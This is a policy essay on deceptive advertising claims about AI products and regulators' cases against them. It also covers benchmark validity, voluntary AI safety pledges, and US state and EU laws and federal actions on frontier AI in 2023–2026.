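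3. The claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, because companies don't usually pay to advertise things that they think buyers don't care about.

The FTC considers the whole advertisement, and accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If an advertisement promised expert advice, a note under the chat window warning of possible mistakes wouldn't necessarily excuse it.

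Under the FTC's policy on substantiation, a seller must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. A seller that writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If a claim doesn't cite specific evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Claims about an AI tool that gives legal advice would therefore need stronger evidence than claims about one that writes birthday poems.

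Suppose a company advertises in January that its software finds 95% of tumours, then runs its first proper trial in June and the software finds 96%. The claim was true, but the company still broke the law in January because it lacked adequate evidence for the claim. The FTC might well not file a complaint, since its policy is that a complaint is often inappropriate once later evidence has proved a claim. But if the company tested a new version in June, the trial wouldn't show that the January claim was true. AI companies replace their models so often that this will be a common problem.

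The FTC applied these rules to AI in guidance from February 2023. According to Freshfields' *The FTC Cautions that Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), the agency warned sellers against claiming results that hold only for certain users or conditions, and told them to have proof before saying that an AI product is better than one without AI. A seller also cannot escape responsibility by calling its technology a "black box" that nobody can understand or test.

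### Whom regulators have pursued

In September 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. An August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) gives the outcomes of the three cases about online shops.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It never tested whether its "robot lawyer" matched a human lawyer. | Paid $193,000; may not claim to replace a professional without evidence |
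| Ascend Ecom | It promised that AI tools would help online shops earn passive income, and defrauded customers of at least $25 million. | Operators banned from marketing business opportunities |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It sold "AI-powered" shops for up to $35,000 without evidence for the promised earnings. | Operators banned from marketing business opportunities |
| FBA Machine | It guaranteed income from shops using AI software, at a cost to customers of more than $15.9 million. | Permanently shut down |
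| Rytr | Its writing tool could produce unlimited fake customer reviews. | Banned from selling a review generator; the FTC later cancelled the order |

Only DoNotPay's case was mainly about what an AI system could do. The three shop cases involved get-rich-quick schemes with AI added to the sales pitch, and Rytr's case was about fake reviews.

The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint did not describe a violation. The complaint had not alleged that anybody published reviews written with Rytr's tool, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit.

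In the same document, the FTC still promises to hold companies accountable when they deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example. But the document weakens EPIC's complaint that OpenAI gives other businesses the means to deceive people. The FTC now says this theory needs something more, such as proof that the supplier knew or had reason to know how its customer would use the product.

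The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed to use clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, although it didn't have that capability. Another adviser, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Claims like Delphia's are the easiest to disprove, because an investigator only has to check whether the technology exists.

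Air AI's claims were closer to those of the large developers. It advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged in August 2025 that customers had lost up to $250,000 each after believing the company's promises about earnings and refunds. In a March 2026 settlement, the FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the operators couldn't pay. They must pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities.

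It may become harder to recover money in such cases. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that in March the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FTC must bring false-advertising cases in court rather than before its own administrative judge. The administrative route was the FTC's only way to recover money from sellers that had broken the general ban on deception but no more specific rule or statute. The ruling binds only part of the country, but companies elsewhere will probably raise the same objection. Air AI allegedly broke specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, but a developer that only exaggerated how well its chatbot reasons might not have broken any such rule.

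### The largest companies

None of these defendants is a leading model developer. When the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, it listed five earlier AI-related cases, against companies including the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and a seller of DNA reports. None of those companies was a leading developer either. No US federal regulator appears to have penalised a leading developer over a claim about what its AI can do.

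That doesn't show that the leading developers' claims are sound. Regulators with few staff may prefer easy cases, and the FTC's policy is to keep most investigations of advertising evidence secret until they end. In 2023, the FTC asked OpenAI for its advertisements, and it has announced no result.

Other bodies have challenged claims by two signatories of the White House commitments. The first, Microsoft, was among the companies whose replies Hickok reviewed. The National Advertising Division, an arm of BBB National Programs, examines American advertising and recommends changes. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that the division found Microsoft had evidence for some claims about what its Copilot assistant does, but recommended that it change or drop others.

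Another claim was that 67% to 75% of users said Copilot made them more productive. According to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025), the study showed that users felt more productive, which was a poor fit for an objective claim. Such perceptions can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Newer tools may do much better, but asking users whether they feel more productive still wouldn't prove it.

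In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million, subject to court approval, to settle a class action over advertisements for a smarter version of its voice assistant, Siri. The plaintiffs said that Apple had "promoted AI capabilities that did not exist at the time", as CTV News reported, and the National Advertising Division had also concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". Apple admitted no wrongdoing. Buyers could get up to $95 each, according to Gioino (2026), in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*. The settlement is about 1,300 times what DoNotPay paid, and it resulted from a private lawsuit rather than regulatory action.

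These two cases support a modest version of Hickok's accusation, that large signatories sometimes advertise more than they can substantiate. They don't show that many signatories do so, and neither involved a claim about surpassing human intelligence.

### When self-regulation checks the evidence

The National Advertising Division is also a form of self-regulation, but it examines evidence far more closely than any AI pledge requires. In August 2026 it ruled on SafelyYou, which sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes. Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* reports that SafelyYou submitted peer-reviewed papers and evidence covering more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years.

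SafelyYou still couldn't support its claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". Its studies found that homes using the system had better outcomes, but homes that buy such a system may also have more staff or train them better. SafelyYou acknowledged in its own report that "no causal attribution" was possible. The division also found "industry-leading" unsupported, so it treated the phrase as a claim that needed evidence rather than as puffery. It accepted a narrower claim, that falls dropped by 40% and emergency visits by 80% "in the senior living communities we serve".

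That decision is generous in one respect, because a reader could easily take the narrower claim to mean that the system caused the drop, which the evidence couldn't show.

Smaller companies can also have good evidence for their AI claims. Simpson Thacher describes a maker of smart bassinets that claimed to use AI to tell parents whether a crying baby might be hungry, gassy or sleepy. The division accepted the claim because the company had peer-reviewed research on the model and evidence of how it performed in the bassinets.

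Companies can ignore the division's recommendations, but it refers those that won't comply to regulators, as it did with a supplement seller in early 2026. Unlike the AI pledges, it has an outside decision-maker, published reasons, a legal standard and backing from a regulator. The FTC doesn't have to agree with its decisions, so a favorable ruling doesn't protect a company from FTC action.

### Do benchmarks support the claims built on them?

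Leading developers publish benchmark scores and make broader claims about what the scores mean. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend asking exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

They apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65%. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that a model is good at specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It largely fails to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, which would need evidence from other kinds of problem, such as logic puzzles or philosophy.

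Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring subjective, and another team might score differently. But it is hard to dispute the basic point that a test can give some evidence of a general ability without showing competence at a very different task.

Another problem is that a lead of a point or two in a launch announcement may be due to chance. If a model answers 65% of 448 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so a rival that scores three points more may be no better. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare the models.

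Benchmark scores can reflect real ability even when they don't prove it. Salaudeen and colleagues warned in September 2025 that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, wouldn't show that an AI system reasons like an expert mathematician. They were right that the evidence couldn't support that conclusion. But about a year later AI was proving conjectures that had defeated experts for decades, so the scores had reflected some real mathematical ability.

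### Surpassing human intelligence

"Intelligence" has no agreed unit of measurement, so a company claiming that its AI surpasses human intelligence would have to specify which tasks it means and which people it is comparing the AI with. The best-known launch statements before July 2024 were narrower than Hickok's example.

In March 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic benchmarks, but acknowledged in the same sentence that it was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". A year later Anthropic said Claude 3 Opus had "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". Google made the strongest claim, that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU.

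Google's evidence was weak. Gemini's score was only 0.2 points above the experts' 89.8%, which the exam's creators had estimated partly from the results of top candidates in real exams. Other researchers later estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contained errors. Gemini also reached 90.0% only with a method that used 32 attempts at each question. With a more common method, it scored 83.7%, below both the experts' estimated score and GPT-4's score.

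OpenAI said that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In 2024, the legal scholar Eric Martínez pointed out that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He put GPT-4 at roughly the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. That result was still remarkable for a machine, but the lower ranking would matter to a customer choosing between software and a lawyer.

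Broader tests gave no support to a claim of general superiority. In November 2023, a team that included Meta researchers published GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but require several steps, such as searching the web and reading a file. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. Any company that told customers in mid-2024 that its product surpassed human intelligence in general would have had no reasonable basis for that claim. Hickok was right about that, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't make the claim in these launch statements. Musk's forecast came closest to Hickok's wording, but his company, xAI, wasn't among the seven.

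By late 2026 the evidence looked very different. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was proved with AI. AI has now solved some of the hardest intellectual problems, which no person had managed to solve.

Although AI can settle a 167-year-old question in mathematics, OpenAI reported in November that its agents, working unaided, had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 25% of the time when the task was to write code for serving models to users. "Surpasses human intelligence" is now true of only some work, so it is a poor description of any product.

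These results make the earlier forecasts look more credible, though they don't supply the evidence that was missing in 2024. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. The many people who mocked such forecasts as hype now look less perceptive than the forecasters. But "conceivable" commits a forecaster to very little, and Musk, who gave a date, was too early.

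### Why promising to report capabilities adds little

Under the sixth White House commitment, on public reports, all sixteen signatories described what their models could do, but far fewer reported adversarial tests or effects on society. One would expect the same pattern without any pledge, because advertising a capability attracts customers and investors, while a disclosed limitation can lose a sale or, as happened to OpenAI, be cited in a legal complaint.

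The commitment doesn't make up for this difference in incentives. It asks companies to report "significant" limitations but lets them decide which ones qualify, and it doesn't require their advertisements to match the report. A company could keep the promise by listing a weakness on page 40 of the report while advertising the product as if the weakness didn't exist.

Reports of limitations can still help if someone compares them with the advertising. SafelyYou's own caveat about causes contradicted its claim to be "proven". A model report could likewise contradict a developer's slogan, though a cautious lawyer might conclude that the report should have omitted the caveat.

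Companies can also have an incentive to understate dangerous capabilities, because many safety frameworks require extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. A company could tell customers that its agents do the work of a researcher and tell safety reviewers that the same agents are nowhere near automating research. Both statements might be true, since one concerns particular tasks and the other a whole job, but neither White House text requires the company to reconcile them.

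Companies sometimes publish unflattering numbers voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its 25% figure. OpenAI published it alongside the news that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so the report as a whole was not bad publicity. The report was still more useful than a slogan, because readers could see from it which work the agents could do and how often they failed.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring developers to state which capability claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are good evidence for them, before anyone uses their AI systems in critical areas such as healthcare. Companies could voluntarily pledge to do this for all their products. For each ability they advertise, they would name the version they tested, the test date, the task, and the conditions under which the system tends to fail at it. This would take little time if a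 company already had the evidence. Otherwise, the company would have to run the test or drop the claim.

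## Whether pledges lead to binding law or delay it

A company that pledged to hold evidence for everything it advertised and then secretly stopped checking might be guilty of deceiving its customers. Some commentators think the same reasoning already makes the 2023 White House commitments enforceable. A promise can also gain force when legislators write it into a statute, or when officials impose consequences for refusing. Critics fear that pledges instead give politicians a reason not to legislate.

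### Can the FTC enforce a pledge?

Four days after the first seven companies signed, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce their promises. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. Executives had affirmed the commitments publicly at the White House, and some companies had repeated them on their websites.

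The FTC has already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own rules. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that included making such a claim. Vague wording isn't a complete defence, because the FTC judges the overall impression a claim gives.

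But these cases were easier than cases over most of the White House commitments would be. A company either has a current Privacy Shield certification or it doesn't, whereas many of the commitments are vague. Advocates of enforcement concede this and identify testing and public reporting as the promises the FTC could act on.

If a company released a powerful new model and never published the safety report it had promised, the FTC could easily prove that it had broken its promise. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it. That would be harder, because few people choose a chatbot by its safety report. The case would be stronger if the company had repeated the promise to business customers, who do ask suppliers about security.

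A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Deception law punishes companies for misleading people, so a company that announces it is dropping a promise faces much less legal risk than one that stops keeping it without telling anyone. Anthropic's public rewrite of its promise to pause, for example, gave the FTC little basis for a deception claim.

The consequences of a first offence are also mild, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for an ordinary deceptive statement. It obtains an order forbidding the practice and can seek fines if the company violates that order. It could fine Google in 2012 only because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

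The 2023 argument ended with a prediction that the FTC could find ways to enforce the commitments "and probably will". More than three years later, neither the FTC nor any state is known to have brought a case over a broken White House commitment. In November 2023, CAIDP cited OpenAI's commitments in a supplement urging the FTC to issue an order, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to such a case.

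The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI have other grounds. The states allege that it misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT in general. A class action over the attack on Hugging Face alleges that OpenAI violated a California computer-fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The 2026 Accord would be even harder to enforce this way, because the companies wrote only what they "believe" each company "should" do. The December deadlines are more useful, because a company that announced it had hired an external auditor when it hadn't would be making a false statement of fact. An agency would still have to choose to bring the case. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. That may mean little, since he was talking about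 people who misuse models, and the FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How safety frameworks became compulsory

Legislators have given pledges much more force than the FTC has. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish them. The legislature found that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

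New York and Illinois followed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give the state laws' main duties and dates.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
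| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models; secure the models; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

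California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Illinois law also provides for civil penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The state fines alone probably won't stop a company from releasing a valuable model, though a public finding that it broke the law might hurt it more than the fine.

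When xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its draft framework had promised, it broke a pledge and faced some criticism. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework breaks California law. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework. The state doesn't have to show that the statement affected what anybody bought, which is one of the main obstacles in an FTC case.

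Fortune reported in February 2026 that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, though it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No public penalty appears to have followed, but the complaint would have had no legal basis in the state a year earlier.

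The dispute also illustrates a weakness that the law inherited from the pledges. Each company still decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how it will respond to them. It can change its framework without anyone's permission, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's retreat from pausing would both be legal. Since a company now risks a fine for breaking its framework but not for writing a vague one, the law may encourage vaguer frameworks.

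Outside audits could limit this if the auditors have a demanding standard to apply. According to Lau and colleagues, California passed two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Beier and MacCarthy note in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law on annual audits. Their endorsement fits the idea that a pledge can be a trial run for binding law.

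The state laws also kept the narrow focus of the later pledges. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, which it defines, roughly, as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It gives a woman rejected by hiring software no more protection than the Seoul commitments did.

### Europe's voluntary code for a compulsory law

The EU has combined a pledge with a law more directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it leaves much of the detail open. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that independent experts drafted with companies and civil society groups. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter promises to write a safety framework, send regulators a report on each covered model, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators.

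Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to show that they are complying, while those that refuse have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

This arrangement keeps much of what supporters like about pledges, because experts can revise the code faster than legislators could amend the Act, and companies help to write it. It avoids the main weakness of the White House texts, because a company that ignores the code still has legal duties and a regulator. It also covers some companies that the American state laws may miss. Mistral, which hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, has to meet the EU's requirements, whereas the main duties in the state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above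 $500 million.

The code is too new to judge how well it works. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. The code, which companies helped write, may also require little more than they were already doing.

### Government pressure without a statute

The federal government has also influenced companies without a new law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on government access to advanced models before their release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, explains how the process is supposed to work.

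1. Agencies design classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
3. After that, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners" chosen in collaboration with the government, rather than to everyone at once.

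Taking part is voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and sets no penalty for refusing. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or wants to become a trusted partner.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the department didn't need a new law to use them. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

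On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, but declined to publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticizes Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It argues that no company could ignore a polite request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

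The GPT-5.6 episode supports this argument, because OpenAI changed its launch plans and its chief executive publicly called the change "bad news". The claim that the administration is punishing companies for refusing its requests has less support. The framework didn't exist in June, so the export controls can't have been a punishment for staying out of it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But every other developer learns what the government can do even from a justified shutdown.

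De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but objects to the lack of rules. A developer can't tell from public information what makes a model "covered", when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out, or how to appeal. Roughly 100 organisations have early access, and nobody has published how the government chose them. The public doesn't learn what the reviewers found.

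The government can keep its tests secret and still make the review process public. De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption published the key lengths that triggered controls, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A public rule could similarly list the hacking abilities that trigger a review of an AI model, and automatically clear the model for release if the government misses its deadline.

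The June process is nearly the reverse of an ordinary pledge when measured against the tests for meaningful governance. Someone other than the company examines the model, and a company that resists has reason to fear the consequences. But outsiders can't see the standards, and the people a model affects have no role in the review. The review concerns hacking, so it doesn't address bias or privacy.

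Some critics of the arrangement still support licensing. Beier and MacCarthy criticise the "secretive, ad hoc licensing system", but they want Congress to create an open one. Under their proposal, a developer would need a licence based on an independent audit, and the government would have a fixed time to object. Congress would also limit export controls, because an administration could otherwise use them to bypass the new law at will.

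### The case that pledges delay law

Critics who say pledges delay binding law got their best evidence from House Speaker Mike Johnson on the day the companies signed the Accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when Johnson was asked about binding rules after the White House meeting, he told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but didn't commit to any legislation. He instead praised the industry's voluntary "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review.

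Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

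Republican Senator Ted Cruz blocked Warner's AI safety bill by objecting to it. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked an AI "kill switch" bill by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had also asked for unanimous consent. Neither bill reached a vote, so these failures don't show how the full Senate would have voted.

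Brian Schatz, a sponsor of the Warner bill, asked why anyone would trust companies heading for the biggest share sales in history to regulate themselves rather than maximise profit, and the companies' own promises are not a reason to trust them.

Tom Wheeler, who had wanted the companies' proposed standards body made enforceable, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines don't limit that freedom.

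Wheeler's point also matters for future law. Wheeler made the underlying objection in *The empty national AI policy framework*, writing of the administration's earlier AI policy framework, "Power does not regulate itself." If Congress made the Accord's four layers compulsory as they stand, a company would have to hire an auditor but could still decide what the auditor examined.

Pledges don't always make legislators less interested in passing laws. Roll Call reported that on the day of the Accord, Republican Senator Thom Tillis suggested lawmakers could find out which "self-imposed" rules the industry thought it could work within, and perhaps base a certification scheme on them. Republican Senator Josh Hawley went further and called for mandatory testing before release.

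### What the companies want from Congress

Defenders of the Accord can point out that its text raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. Mark Zuckerberg described it as "a start", according to Duball, and Dario Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber and colleagues. These remarks commit the companies to nothing, and the Accord's phrase "may make sense" is a very weak promise to support legislation. The companies' detailed proposals are better evidence of their intentions.

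OpenAI published a plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the same day as the June executive order. The company writes that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". It wants Congress to build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, with compulsory safety frameworks, annual audits, incident reports, security for model weights, protection for whistleblowers, and enforceable consequences for companies that don't comply. It calls this "reverse federalism", because the states try out the rules and Congress then adopts them.

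OpenAI also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to evaluate the most capable models before release once the center has enough staff and expertise. But the center could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI doesn't say how large the fines should be for breaking the other rules.

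OpenAI supports a federal law on severe AI risks but wants it to override state laws on the same risks, which worries critics. States could still regulate other subjects, such as the protection of young people, so New York City's rules on hiring software would probably survive. But California could no longer tighten SB 53 if the federal law proved too weak.

OpenAI had earlier tried to use voluntary arrangements as a substitute for state rules. In August 2025 it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature passed SB 53 the next month without an exemption that broad.

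Anthropic's position is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November sequel to his September essay, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and for the government to have the power to block risky training. In October, Politico had published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

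Senators as well as companies have considered overriding state law. A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would have done so while creating a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That could be worthwhile if the federal rules were stronger than the state ones. Beier and MacCarthy suggest that federal law override state law only on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, leaving state consumer protection, privacy and injury laws in place.

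The companies' public support for legislation is evidence against the claim that they make pledges purely to avoid it. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reports that their chief executives were calling for regulation in mid-September, while Trump and Congress showed little urgency to act. But a company can sincerely want a law and still lobby for a weak one, and calling for regulation is easier when the president opposes it.

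### What the order of events can show

The dates don't support the simplest version of the delay argument, in which Congress stopped trying to legislate after the companies signed the Accord. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) already described consensus as elusive and Trump as opposed to regulation. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that by the next day the chance of action before the November elections was "essentially shut". In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September, hours before the White House released the Accord.

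Cruz's objection to the Warner bill also came before the Accord's release, and Roll Call doesn't list the Accord among his reasons. He thought the bill gave the safety board too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and said federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also cited competition with China and said he was working on another bill about catastrophic risk.

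The Accord therefore can't explain these failures unless senators knew it was coming. They may have known, since the White House and the companies must have discussed the text beforehand. A pledge can relieve pressure on legislators even before companies sign it. Only the senators' accounts or records could settle this. Johnson used the Accord to defend inaction, but that doesn't show Johnson would have supported a law without it.

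It is just as hard to blame the 2023 commitments for the lack of a federal law in the three years that followed. Congress had already spent years debating a general privacy law without passing one. Trump's opposition and the dispute over state laws could each explain much of the delay in 2026. The commitments might still have lengthened the delay, but nobody has measured by how much.

Supporters who credit pledges with producing laws also have difficulty showing cause, because lawmakers were working on compulsory rules before the Seoul summit in May 2024. EU negotiators had agreed on rules for the most capable general-purpose models in December 2023. The sponsor of California's SB 1047 introduced it in February 2024. That bill was stricter than SB 53 and would have required developers to write safety plans. Compulsory frameworks might have arrived without the Seoul commitments, perhaps at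 about the same time.

The findings in SB 53 are stronger evidence, because in them the legislature referred to what companies were already doing. They suggest that voluntary practice influenced what the law requires, and that practice may also have weakened the law. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which requires neither. The companies' frameworks gave legislators a ready-made compromise, but Newsom might have refused anything stricter even without them.

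Legislators can also write laws without a pledge to copy. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits employers from relying on AI alone to make discipline and firing decisions. Neither White House text mentions such decisions. A pledge also doesn't necessarily stop a bill that has already been introduced. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, companies made their White House promises on image-based sexual abuse that September, and Congress passed the Act the following year.

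If Congress takes up a federal AI bill in 2027, how it treats the state laws will be better evidence than the dates of September 2026. A law that added fixed standards and penalties to the Accord's external audits would support the view that pledges are a trial run for binding law. If companies instead used the Accord to persuade Congress to override SB 53 and let them define their own controls, the pledge would have helped remove a binding law.
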